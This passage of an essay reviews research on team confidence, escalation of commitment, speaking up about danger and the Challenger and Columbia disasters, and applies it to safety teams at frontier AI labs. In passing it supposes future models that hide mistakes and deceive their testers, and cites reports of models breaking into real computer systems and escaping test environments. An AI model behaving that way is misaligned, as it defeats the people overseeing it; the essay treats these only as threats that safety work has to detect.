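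There is even less direct evidence about persistence after failure. *Collective efficacy*, a University of Debrecen textbook chapter, states that confident teams put in more effort after failing, and cites a 1992 experiment by Hodges and Carron with groups of three. But *The impact of collective efficacy beliefs on effort and persistence* (Greenlees, Graydon and Maynard, 1999) did not support the researchers' predictions about who would persist. Each of their 22 participants rode an exercise bike in a group of three whose other two members were secretly working for the researchers. After the first ride, the researchers gave participants false feedback to raise or lower their confidence in the group. Participants with low confidence then made less effort, while those with high confidence kept theirs up. To test persistence, the researchers then told every group that it had failed. With so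 few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Other researchers have asked members about their group's future rather than observing what they do. *Group efficacy and group effectiveness* reports that more confident groups also rated higher on viability, which is roughly the ability and willingness to keep working together. People who say they would carry on may still leave when the work goes badly. *Why Teams “Give Up” On Each Other* followed one team through a season of constant losses and suggests that its members may have used their beliefs about the team to protect their beliefs about themselves. If safety researchers do the same, one who still feels capable could lose faith in the team and leave to work elsewhere. A single team is too little evidence to know how common this is.

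### Whether confidence causes success

Vancouver objected to the usual evidence for Bandura's theory because past success can produce confidence. *Collective Efficacy, Group Goals, and Group Performance of a Muscular Endurance Task* shows that confidence and performance can be strongly correlated when people have just seen what they can do. Groups of three did an endurance exercise, rated their confidence and set goals, then repeated the exercise. The correlations among confidence, goals and performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

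Ability can also raise both confidence and performance. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.6 with confidence, because people have a fair idea of how good they are, and also 0.6 with performance. Confidence and performance will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, even if confidence has no effect on performance. Stajkovic and colleagues found almost exactly this correlation across 96 studies. Their result alone therefore can't rule out ability as the explanation, though this example doesn't prove that it is.

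Porter and colleagues measured confidence before the main task, so a team's final score could not have caused its rating. But the teams had already trained and practised for about 75 minutes, and one statement they rated was that members had "excellent task skills". Teams that were good at the game would have known it by then and would also have had more time to help each other, so skill could explain some of the link between confidence and helping.

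Correlations are also harder to interpret when the same people rate both variables. Dizon and colleagues surveyed 144 healthcare students in Hong Kong once, at the end of a four-week course. The students rated their team's efficacy and their own skills in working with other professions, and the correlations between the two were 0.51 or 0.52. Students who enjoyed the course may have rated both highly. One statement in the efficacy questionnaire was about whether students were satisfied with their team's performance, which reflects their judgement of past work more than their belief about what the team can do. Dizon and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause and that collecting every answer in one survey probably inflated some of the correlations. In a meta-analysis of research on innovation, Hulsheger (2009) reported that team characteristics correlated considerably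 more strongly with innovation when people rated their own innovation than when researchers used independent ratings or objective measures.

Findings are harder to explain away when a study follows teams over time and measures their performance with data from outside the teams. De Jong, de Ruyter and Wetzels (2006), in *Linking Employee Confidence to Performance*, studied 51 self-managing teams at a large European bank. According to Boise State University's summary of the same title, employees filled in the same questionnaire at the start and end of a seven-month period. The researchers also surveyed each team's customers both times and took the team's revenue from the bank's records.

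With two rounds of data, researchers can test whether a team's confidence in January helps to predict its revenue in August, and whether its revenue in January helps to predict its confidence in August. De Jong and colleagues found that both were true for team efficacy, a team's confidence in its ability to do specific tasks. The same held when they used customers' ratings of the service instead of revenue. Success made teams more confident, and that confidence was followed by more success, which is the upward spiral that Lindsley and colleagues had described in theory.

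Group potency, by contrast, did not predict later revenue or better service, although good service predicted later potency. General confidence in these teams looked more like a result of doing well than a reason for it. The evidence on potency is mixed, however. Pearce (2002), in *Confidence at the Group Level of Analysis*, found that potency and effectiveness each predicted the other over time in 71 teams managing change at an American car company, though the teams' own members gave some of the effectiveness ratings. *Antecedents and Consequences of Group Potency*, a study of 60 bank teams, links potency to higher customer ratings of service but lower service profitability. Confidence can apparently help with one goal and hurt another, so if a lab's confident teams met more launch dates, the lab would still need to check whether they also found more flaws.

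Even the study of 51 bank teams can't rule out every other cause. A good manager who joined a team shortly before the first survey might raise its confidence at once and its revenue a few months later, even if confidence had no effect on revenue. And a correlation measures only a straight-line trend, so it can miss a case in which confidence helps up to a point and then does harm.

### Teams that cannot see their score

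The bank teams had customers and revenue to tell them how they were doing. Safety teams often have nothing comparable, and the link between confidence and performance tends to be weaker where people have less to go on:

| Teams | What they had to go on when they rated themselves | Correlation between confidence and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Groups doing an endurance exercise | They had just done the same exercise | 0.73 or more |
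| Student managers with a clear task (Gibson) | 90 minutes' work on defined problems | 0.35 |
| Students defending an airspace (Porter and colleagues) | 75 minutes' training and practice | 0.22 |
| Police and military commanders (Mattingsdal and colleagues) | Long careers, but no practice at the simulation | 0.08 |
| Student managers with an unclear task (Gibson) | 90 minutes' work on vague problems | −0.09 |

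These studies differ in many other ways, so the table is only a rough comparison. But it fits the simple explanation that people can judge their team accurately when they have seen it succeed or fail at the same kind of task.

The detector team knows that its detector missed 40 of 100 planted mistakes, so its confidence about catching more of them after a repair may be a reasonable guide. But the lab wants to know whether the detector will work on the next model, which may hide its mistakes in ways that nobody thought to test. The team has no score for that, so its confidence about it deserves much less trust.

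None of these correlations measures a team's confidence that it will be heard, either. When a bank team sells more, revenue rises without the team having to persuade anyone that the sales took place, but a safety team has to persuade an executive to act on its findings.

Gibson suggested two ways confidence might matter over a longer period on an unclear task. Confident groups might keep searching until they found an approach that worked, or they might miss their targets so often that they lost confidence. A team can only lose confidence this way if it knows it is missing its targets. The Norwegian commanders rated themselves again after the last of their 36 missions, and their confidence had hardly changed. It had a correlation of only 0.04 with the experts' judgement of how well they had handled the war.

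## Experiments and repeated measurements of overconfidence in teams

Confident teams do better on average, but a manager can't judge from that whether a particular team is too confident. To study overconfidence, researchers have measured the same teams' confidence several times during a project, or looked for a level beyond which more confidence is associated with worse results. Others have arranged for people to succeed and then changed the conditions that made success possible. The results suggest that confidence does harm mainly when a team has little evidence for it, or when the evidence comes from conditions that no longer hold.

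### Confidence at the start of a project

Goncalo and colleagues tested their idea that teams can become confident too soon by studying students who wrote group reports. In their first study, an instructor randomly assigned 167 undergraduates to 42 teams, most with four members. The teams had about ten weeks to work. After three weeks, and again in the last week before they handed in the report, members rated their team's ability to do well. The instructor, who didn't know what the researchers expected, graded the reports out of 100. The average grade was 93.3, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4.20.

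The researchers then used regression, which estimates how the grade varies with one factor while the others stay fixed. The coefficient was −0.35 for early confidence and 0.40 for late confidence. Multiplying each by 4.20 converts it into grade points. Of two teams that were equally confident at the end, one that had started a standard deviation more confident than the other would be expected to score about 1.5 points lower. A standard deviation of extra confidence at the end was worth about 1.7 points. If "high" means one standard deviation above average, the expected grades are:

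| | Average confidence at the end | High confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence early on | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| High confidence early on | 91.9 | 93.5 |

A team that was highly confident throughout did about as well as an average team. Most teams that began confident also ended confident, so the effects of early and late confidence roughly cancelled out, and the plain correlation between early confidence and grades was only 0.08.

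The low grades therefore belong to teams whose confidence fell. These teams may have planned badly because they felt sure of themselves. Or their members may have noticed in the final week that the report was poor, in which case their early confidence did no harm. Likewise, if the detector team is less confident in month five than in month one, that may just be because it has seen the test results.

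In a second study, Goncalo and colleagues examined how early confidence might harm teams. They surveyed 262 students in 72 teams five times, roughly a week apart, asking about the teams' confidence and how often members disagreed about who should do what. Teams that were more confident in the first survey had slightly fewer of these disagreements in the second (a coefficient of −0.18), and teams with more disagreements in the second survey got better grades (0.53). By the last survey, these disagreements were associated with worse grades (−0.37). The researchers suggest that late disputes often reverse earlier decisions, so people take them personally.

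This effect is modest. Multiplying −0.18 by 0.53 gives about −0.10, and the standard deviation of grades was 3.57, so a one-standard-deviation increase in early confidence lowered grades by about a third of a point through missed disagreements. A separate regression, similar to the one in the first study, put the total reduction at about 1.2 points. By this rough comparison, missed disagreements explain less than a third of that reduction, not all of it as Goncalo and colleagues concluded.

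The benefit of disagreement also appeared only in the second of the five surveys, so it could be a coincidence. An earlier study by Jehn and Mannix had suggested instead that early disagreement of this kind was harmful.

Goncalo and colleagues suggest encouraging team members to debate how they will work, rather than making teams less confident. This takes little enough time to be worth trying even on weak evidence. The detector team could have spent an afternoon of its first month debating whether the people who build the detector should also plant the mistakes it has to find. If the same people do both, they may plant only the kinds of mistake they have already thought of.

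### Looking for a bend in the curve

Some researchers expect the relationship between confidence and performance to look like an upside-down U, with the best results somewhere below the maximum. They test for this by adding a squared term to the regression:

performance = b × confidence − c × confidence²

The curve peaks where confidence equals b/(2c). Suppose that teams rate their confidence from 1 to 5, b is 16 and c is 2. Performance at the five levels is then 14, 24, 30, 32 and 30, with the peak at a confidence of 4. The ordinary correlation across these five points is 0.86, so a researcher who calculated only that would conclude that more confidence is always better.

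A squared term can also mislead in the opposite direction. If c were 1.5, the peak would be at about 5.3, beyond the top of the scale, so extra confidence would help less and less but never hurt. A statistical test can detect a curve in both cases, so finding one does not show that the most confident teams do worse.

Rapp, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Team Goal Monitoring in the Curvilinear Relationship*, predicted that confidence and performance would follow an upside-down U across 153 technology sales teams. They collected data at different times and from more than one source, including sales figures, which makes the study stronger than a single survey. They found a significant curve, and its shape depended on how closely teams monitored progress towards their goals.

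If Vancouver is right that confident people underestimate how far they have to go, monitoring their progress should protect them. A sales team that checks its revenue against its target every week can't easily believe it has already met it, but a safety team has to produce its own figures. The detector team could ask a colleague to plant new mistakes every fortnight and count how many the detector misses.

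Closeness between members may make overconfidence worse. Park, Kim and Gully (2017), in *Effect of Cohesion on the Curvilinear Relationship Between Team Efficacy and Performance*, studied 324 employees in 34 work teams. The curve relating a team's belief in its own ability to its performance was more pronounced in cohesive teams than in others. This fits Janis's suspicion of close-knit groups better than most laboratory research does. But testing whether cohesion changes a curve requires estimating at least five coefficients. With 34 teams, that leaves about seven teams per coefficient, so one or two unusual teams could change the result.

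The most confident groups may go wrong because they stop examining their options. *Collective efficacy and vigilant problem solving in group decision making* (Tasa and Whyte, 2005) studied this. A vigilant group identifies the problem, decides what a good solution would need to achieve, and weighs the advantages and drawbacks of each option. Goncalo and colleagues cite the work as evidence that groups become less vigilant when their confidence is excessive or exceeds their ability. In the detector team, the first sign of trouble might be that nobody compares repairing the detector with trying another method.

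These findings are about a team's confidence in its own task, so they apply more directly to safety teams than to the companies around them. None of them shows where the peak would be for a safety team.

### Confidence and silence in company teams

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, found that a group's sense of invulnerability and its habit of silencing doubters had little in common, though Janis had counted both as symptoms of groupthink. They studied 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team agreed on a crisis it had faced in the past year, and its members then separately answered questions about how the team had behaved and how well it had coped.

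The questionnaire covered six of Janis's symptoms, but the answers were too inconsistent to measure a single condition. The symptoms fell into two groups. In the first, which concerned silence, members criticised people who questioned the chosen solution, explained away information that contradicted it, and kept objections to themselves for the sake of unity. In the second, which concerned conviction, members believed their solution was ethical, agreed on it completely, and felt confident that they could produce good solutions.

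Because the same people had rated everything, Choi and Kim also compared behaviour ratings from half of each team's members with performance ratings from the other half. Conviction correlated at 0.47 with performance and at −0.41 with poor decision-making, such as considering few alternatives or having no backup plan. Silence correlated at 0.44 with poor decision-making. Its correlation with performance was −0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero.

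The performance ratings may partly explain the conviction, because people whose team got through a crisis may remember it as more united and capable than it was. The three-statement scale used to measure conviction was also unreliable (0.45, when researchers usually want at least 0.70). The study is therefore weak evidence that conviction helps, but it gives a reason to measure conviction and silence separately.

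In the safety team with four optimists and one doubter, a manager could apply this distinction by watching how the optimists respond when the doubter speaks. If they ask why and change the test, their confidence may be harmless.

Contact with outsiders was even more closely related to performance than conviction was. Teams that communicated with other groups and got resources from them reported coping better (0.56), while communication and use of resources within the team were only weakly related to coping (0.16). A safety team that finds a serious flaw shortly before a launch similarly needs computing power, time and decisions from people outside the team.

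### Companies that keep doing what worked

The clearest evidence on whole companies comes from firms whose markets changed suddenly. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied 25 American airlines and 125 trucking companies before and after the US government deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. They compared each company's profitability over the previous five years with its industry's, and measured how much its strategy changed over the next five, using ratios such as marketing costs per mile flown.

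Companies that had been more successful changed less, with coefficients of 0.83 for the airlines and 0.24 for the trucking companies. Those that changed less then saw a bigger fall in profitability. The coefficients were −0.82 for the airlines and −0.13 for the trucking companies, though the trucking result was only borderline statistically significant.

The evidence that persistence caused the fall is weaker than the airline figure suggests. Companies that have had five unusually good years will often do less well in the next five whatever they do, because some of their success was luck. The airlines that had done best also changed least, and the researchers did not adjust for past success when they estimated the harm from persistence. Large airlines also tended to change less, and with only 25 airlines it is hard to separate the effects of size and persistence.

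Audia and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 168 final-year students each managed an imaginary mobile phone company alone. For the first eight rounds, the way to grow was to spend heavily on advertising and sales staff while expanding the network. Then the government opened the market to more competition and growth slowed, so price cuts and alliances worked better. The researchers had randomly given some students better advice at the start, which made those students more successful in the early rounds.

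The more successful students stuck more closely to the old strategy after the change (a correlation of 0.40), and those who stuck to it lost more profit (−0.74). Confidence seems to have been part of the reason they persisted. Students who felt more capable of reaching a high market share persisted more (0.40), as did those who set themselves higher goals (0.50). Most students noticed that the government had changed the rules, but noticing did not correlate with persistence.

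Students could also buy advice from executives who had supported them in the past or from ones who had questioned their judgement. Success didn't reduce how much information they bought overall, but it slightly reduced how much they bought from critics (−0.18). Audia and colleagues sensibly recommend that successful managers listen to critics, though the simple correlation between buying critics' advice and persisting was only −0.11.

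The experiment also has a flaw. The successful students had received detailed tips about the strategy that later stopped working, so they may have stuck with it because an apparent expert had recommended it, rather than because success had made them confident.

This research bears mainly on the people who run a frontier lab, and on their confidence in building rather than in solving. A lab that has always managed to fix its models' faults after release might keep relying on this when a model becomes able to do serious damage before anyone can fix it. Its executives could know that the new model is more dangerous and still keep the old release process, much as the students knew that the market had changed. Successful people may also seek a little less advice from critics, and a safety team's warnings would then count as such advice.

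Audia and colleagues were unsure whether their findings apply to high-technology industries, where change is continuous and often unexpected. Audia and Goncalo later studied inventors in one such industry, hard-disk drives, in *Success and Creativity over Time* (2007). Goncalo and colleagues cite that work as evidence that success makes people less motivated to look beyond solutions that have already worked. This concern also applies to safety researchers, since a team known for one kind of detector may keep building that kind.

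### Putting more into a failing project

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to allocate research money within a company. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. Staw proposed that people want to justify their own decisions.

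It is uncertain how far to trust Staw's result. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, lists two attempts to replicate his experiment. One failed in 2021, and the other had mixed results in 2022. Researchers have also studied escalation in many other ways, and *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews more than 35 years of this work in a meta-analysis of what causes escalation. The doubts about Staw's experiment are a reason for caution about his explanation, but they don't show that escalation is rare.

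Confidence could encourage escalation because people who feel capable expect to rescue a project that others would abandon. Whyte examined this link in *When success breeds failure* (1997) and, with Saks, in *The Effects of Self-Efficacy on Behavior in Escalation Situations* (2007). *Self-efficacy's mediating role in success-bred escalation* (Goltz, 1999) found that people whose success had been increasing became more confident. When the rewards stopped, they failed more than people whose success had been decreasing, but only temporarily. If the same is true of safety teams, a confident team might waste a few weeks on a hopeless method before changing course. That delay would be tolerable in a five-year research programme but serious when training of the next model starts in ten weeks.

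How people explain a failure may matter as much as how confident they are. Goncalo and colleagues cite research by Silver, Mitchell and Gist (1995) in which confident people tended to blame bad luck for negative feedback, while those with little confidence blamed their own lack of ability. If the detector team blamed bad luck, it would run the same detector again on another set of mistakes, but if it blamed its own ability, it might look for a better method or give up.

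Clear feedback can stop experienced people from investing more in a failing project. Petroleum geologists who read about an oil exploration venture became less willing to pay for another well as the number of dry wells rose, and they also thought the next well was less likely to produce oil. Students showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. A detector that misses 40 of 100 planted mistakes gives its team feedback almost as clear as a dry well. A company that has spent months training a model may not get such clear feedback, because a worrying test result can mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test is bad. Its executives also have a large investment that depends on the test being bad.

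## Evidence from hospitals, factories and spaceflight on speaking up about danger

A worrying test result can't stop a launch unless someone reports it and someone with authority acts on it. Safety researchers have studied both steps for decades. Some survey many workplaces during normal operations. Others reconstruct a few disasters, and often find that someone had known about the danger for years.

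### Admitting mistakes in a furniture company

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) compared two shared beliefs that might help teams learn, psychological safety and team efficacy. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated both beliefs and their team's *learning behaviour*, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. For each team, two or three managers who received its work also rated its learning.

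Psychological safety and efficacy each predicted learning when Edmondson tested them separately. When she put both into one regression, the result depended on who had rated the learning. With the members' own ratings, the coefficient was 0.70 for psychological safety and 0.11 for efficacy, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. With the managers' ratings, the coefficients were 0.35 and 0.22, and efficacy still predicted learning. The paper's abstract mentions only the result from the members' ratings.

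Members who like their team may rate everything about it highly, which could partly explain the correlation of 0.80 between their ratings of safety and learning. Managers also seem to have rated teams on a general impression, since their ratings of learning and performance had a correlation of 0.81. The efficacy questionnaire was less reliable than the one on psychological safety (0.63 against 0.82), which would make efficacy look less important than it is. Psychological safety probably does more for learning than confidence does, but the study doesn't show that confidence is irrelevant. A single survey also can't rule out that teams feel safe because they have learned well.

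Members of a team that stained furniture parts told Edmondson that they used to answer complaints about drips by looking for faults in the complainer's work. By the time of the interviews, they thanked the person and fixed the drips. If they were unsure about a part, they asked a colleague to inspect it without saying what worried them. The detector team could do the same by giving a colleague a batch of the model's work without saying which items look suspicious. A member of a team that produced brochures, by contrast, said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

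Psychological safety has since become a popular idea in technology companies, helped by Google's study of its own teams, but it covers only part of what a safety team needs. Edmondson reasoned that people will reveal an error if they expect not to be punished and expect the information to be used. But her efficacy questions covered only the team's ability to do its work, so her study did not test confidence in being heard.

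### Why a better unit can report more errors

Edmondson had become interested in the subject because of a surprising result. She had expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that, across eight units, the detected error rate was higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

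A second researcher, who did not know these results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that in punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse felt treated like a naughty two-year-old after a mistake. In open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

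Edmondson studied only eight units and found the explanation only after seeing the unexpected result. But counts of reported errors can mislead. If staff in an open unit make 100 errors and report 60% of them, while staff in a frightened unit make 150 and report 10%, the open unit records 60 errors and the frightened one records 15. The more dangerous unit then looks four times safer.

One remedy is to find out what share of errors people report:

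estimated errors = reported errors ÷ share of planted errors that people report

If people in the open unit reported 12 of 20 planted errors, their 60 reports of real errors would give an estimated total of 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. If people in the frightened unit reported 2 of 20, their 15 reports would give 15 ÷ 0.1 = 150. No hospital should plant drug errors, but a lab can safely plant flaws in its own test results and count how many its staff report. The estimate is good only if the planted flaws are about as easy to notice, and as embarrassing to report, as the real ones.

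Without such a check, it is hard to compare labs by the incidents they disclose. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems, but this could mean that it had worse models, better monitoring or greater candour than a company that reported nothing.

### Safety climate and accidents

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 safety studies of workers such as nurses, miners, firefighters and oil workers. The corrected correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.14 for individuals and −0.39 for groups, so climate accounts for about 2% of the variance in accidents among individuals and 15% among groups. Averaging people's answers removes some individual variation, which may partly explain the larger group figure. Groups under more work pressure also had more accidents (a correlation of 0.33), a link almost as strong as the one with climate as a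 whole.

Climate was more closely related to how people behaved. Among individuals, it correlated at 0.48 with following safety rules and 0.59 with voluntary safety activities, though the difference could be due to chance. Raising an unwelcome concern is usually voluntary, so the second correlation weakly supports the idea that climate affects who speaks up. However, most of these people rated their own behaviour.

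Accidents can also change the safety climate. After a colleague loses a finger, people may reasonably conclude that management doesn't care about safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether climate or injuries came first. A group's climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate. Part of the link between a good climate and fewer injuries therefore probably exists because having fewer injuries improves the climate.

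The average correlation between safety climate and injuries, −0.24, is distinguishable from zero, but Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 in some workplaces to 0.18 in others. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. A lab that moves a hundred people between teams in a month would need to repeat its climate survey often.

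Underreporting affects these studies too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported. If frightened workers hide more injuries, workplaces with a bad climate look safer than they are, and the studies underestimate the benefit of a good one.

A more serious problem for applying this research to AI is that most of the injuries studied are small and common, such as falls and cuts, whereas frontier labs worry most about rare disasters. A company can prevent common injuries and neglect rare disasters, or the reverse. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, executives were on board partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. Similarly, a lab that is good at stopping its model from giving rude answers may be no better than its rivals at stopping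 it from breaking out of a test environment.

### How Challenger's damaged seals became acceptable

Researchers have to follow one warning over several years to see how people come to tolerate a rare danger. The best-known case is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal.

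In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what had gone wrong the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a departure from their own standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

The original standard did not allow hot gas to damage the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them, but the shuttle landed safely. Engineers studied the damage and judged that flights could continue. When more rings came back eroded in 1984 and 1985, they worked out how much erosion a ring could survive. The gas had eaten about a third of the way through the worst ring that managers considered, and tests suggested that a ring would still seal with three times as much damage. Managers described this as a safety factor of three.

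The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought this was absurd. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has a fault that its designers did not expect, not a safety factor of three. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood the joint. But each safe landing made the damage seem more normal.

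The warning signs became more serious during 1985. After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), engineers found that gas had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint. On a later flight, the first ring failed to seal and gas eroded the backup. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the joint, then waived it for each flight that followed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were trying to fix the design but could not get enough help. In October one of them, Bob Ebeling, began a memo with the word "HELP!" and complained that their task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means".

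On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged the evidence. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, and temperature did not seem to matter much among these because one had taken place on a warm day. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern much clearer, since rings had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below but on only three of about twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

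Feynman also found that people at NASA disagreed about the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers' estimates went as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lowest rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

A record of success could not have justified the managers' figure. If every flight carries the same risk, then after n flights without a disaster, the highest risk still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is

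1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. With n = 24 for the flights before it, the formula gives about 12%. The record was therefore compatible with a risk of nearly one in eight per flight, and could not by itself justify the managers' estimate of one in 100,000.

Accounts still differ on how much the managers were to blame. Vaughan argued that they followed NASA's procedures, with data and signatures to support the decision at each stage, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, put more weight on the pressures at NASA and its contractor, which they believe kept the engineers' warnings from determining the decision. If Vaughan is right, managers who were more honest could have reached the same decision by following the same procedures.

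The engineers at Thiokol had worked on the joint for months and objected to the launch in front of their customer, but they did not have the power to stop it. Training staff to speak up would not have solved that problem.

### How Columbia's falling foam became routine

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, and the next 87 shuttle missions returned safely. Columbia was lost in 2003 in an accident that began with a different part but followed a similar course.

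The shuttle's fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. Under the shuttle's design requirements, debris from the tank should not hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, because its heat shield was fragile. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that technicians had to replace more than 300 heat tiles. But the orbiter had landed safely, and as the same thing happened on flight after flight, people began to treat foam damage as a maintenance job.

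In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a space shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. Managers decided not to classify this as an "in-flight anomaly", a label that would have made it harder to fly again before resolving the problem. They asked for a study instead, and let its deadline slip until after Columbia's mission. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers, who saw foam as a familiar problem, did not get them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

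In its report later that year, the board that investigated the accident criticised NASA's "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". It also described the pressure to launch an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, as NASA had promised. Managers had received a computer screensaver that counted down to that day. The board thought the date might have subtly influenced how managers handled both the foam loss in October and the strike on Columbia. This is plausible, though nobody can know whether they would have decided differently with another six months.

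In both accidents, managers reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail, and Columbia's engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. A frontier lab would make the same mistake if it refused a safety team five days to investigate a flaw because the team had not yet proved it was serious.

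### Organisations that expect to be wrong

Since the 1980s, researchers have also studied *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with surprisingly few disasters. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres are the usual examples. According to Kroll and colleagues, staff in these organisations treat small irregularities as information about the whole system, check one another's work, and investigate failures mainly to improve the system rather than to find someone to blame. The psychologist Karl Weick and the management scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe call part of this attitude a "preoccupation with failure".

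On the carrier USS Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the planes in the air to bases on shore until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck. The crew saw that admitting a mistake could stop flight operations and that their commanders thought the disruption was worthwhile. That probably made them more confident that they would be heard than a poster about speaking up would have.

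In organisations like this, doubt is part of being good at the job. A crew can be very confident that it will cope with surprises and still doubt that it has thought of them all. This fits the evidence from experiments that confidence is most harmful when it makes people skip preparation. It also suggests using a *premortem*, in which the members of a project imagine before it starts that it has already failed, and write down the reasons. The detector team could spend an hour imagining that the next model had deceived everyone, and each member could explain how the detector had missed it.

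The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that in some complex systems failures will combine in ways nobody can foresee, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. Kroll and colleagues accept that danger but think new controls can help if engineers check them against a model of the whole system. This gives labs a reason to test how their detectors, filters and human reviewers work together, as well as separately.

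### Choosing cases by how they ended

Researchers chose to study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, and aircraft carriers because they usually avoid it. Choosing cases by their outcome makes it hard to know which habits cause accidents. Suppose that 80 of 100 engineering programmes come to accept a known fault, and that 10 of the 100 end in disaster, including 8 of those 80. Investigators who studied only the disasters would find this normalised deviance in 80% of them, and it would look like a powerful cause. But it would be just as common in the programmes that avoided disaster, and the risk of disaster would be 10% with or without it.

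Hindsight distorts accident investigations, as it did Janis's case studies of groupthink, because investigators already know which memos to look for. NASA had hundreds of critical parts and could not have stopped flying for every doubt about them.

The Columbia accident partly answers the objection, because Vaughan had described the normalisation of deviance seven years earlier and so did not invent the idea to explain it. The surveys of safety climate also include workplaces that had few accidents, and they support the general claim that a workplace's attitude to danger matters. But they measure attitudes to safety in general rather than the gradual acceptance of a particular fault. The shuttle investigations are therefore good evidence that success can make people accept a warning, but they are little help in estimating how often this leads to disaster.

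### Applying these lessons to AI labs

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating the mistakes that led to earlier disasters. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a test that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed it. An AI lab whose model fails a safety test could similarly decide that the test was too strict.

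They also warn, in a section headed "Culture is not an operating system", against treating culture as something a company can install. For example, a company might appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when others can tell the dissent is only procedural. They think it matters more whether the organisation agreed beforehand to act on concerns or argues about each one afresh.

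Technology companies already make this kind of agreement about keeping their services running. At Google and elsewhere, reliability engineers use an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. If the service exceeds that limit, the company delays new features. Executives can override the rule but must explain why afterwards. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes has a similar form. Kroll and colleagues point out that error budgets suit the company's own interests, since customers leave if a service keeps failing. Where safety conflicts with those interests, they expect regulation to be needed.

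The paper interprets past disasters and does not test its recommendations, so the objection about choosing cases by outcome applies to it too. It also rejects the idea of AI itself as a potential disaster and argues that researchers should concentrate on how people use particular systems. This makes it a less complete guide for labs whose safety teams are trying to find out whether a future model will deceive them.

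Frontier AI also lacks the settled engineering standards of these older industries. NASA's engineers could at least see that the O-rings had violated a written requirement. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that most emerging AI standards cover single components and that nobody yet knows how to make the broader ones work in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent" and says that developers can strongly influence what those assessors examine and publish. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has called for nuclear-style practice, but staff at a nuclear plant work within agreed physical limits.

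Without an agreed limit, a lab may not notice that its standards are slipping. Suppose the detector team wanted to catch 90 of 100 planted mistakes. The detector catches 60, the lab releases the model with extra monitoring, and no one reports harm. When the next detector catches 58, people may compare it with the last one and call it normal. If the team had written down 90 as a condition for release, and only someone outside the project could change it, the lab would at least have to decide openly to accept less.

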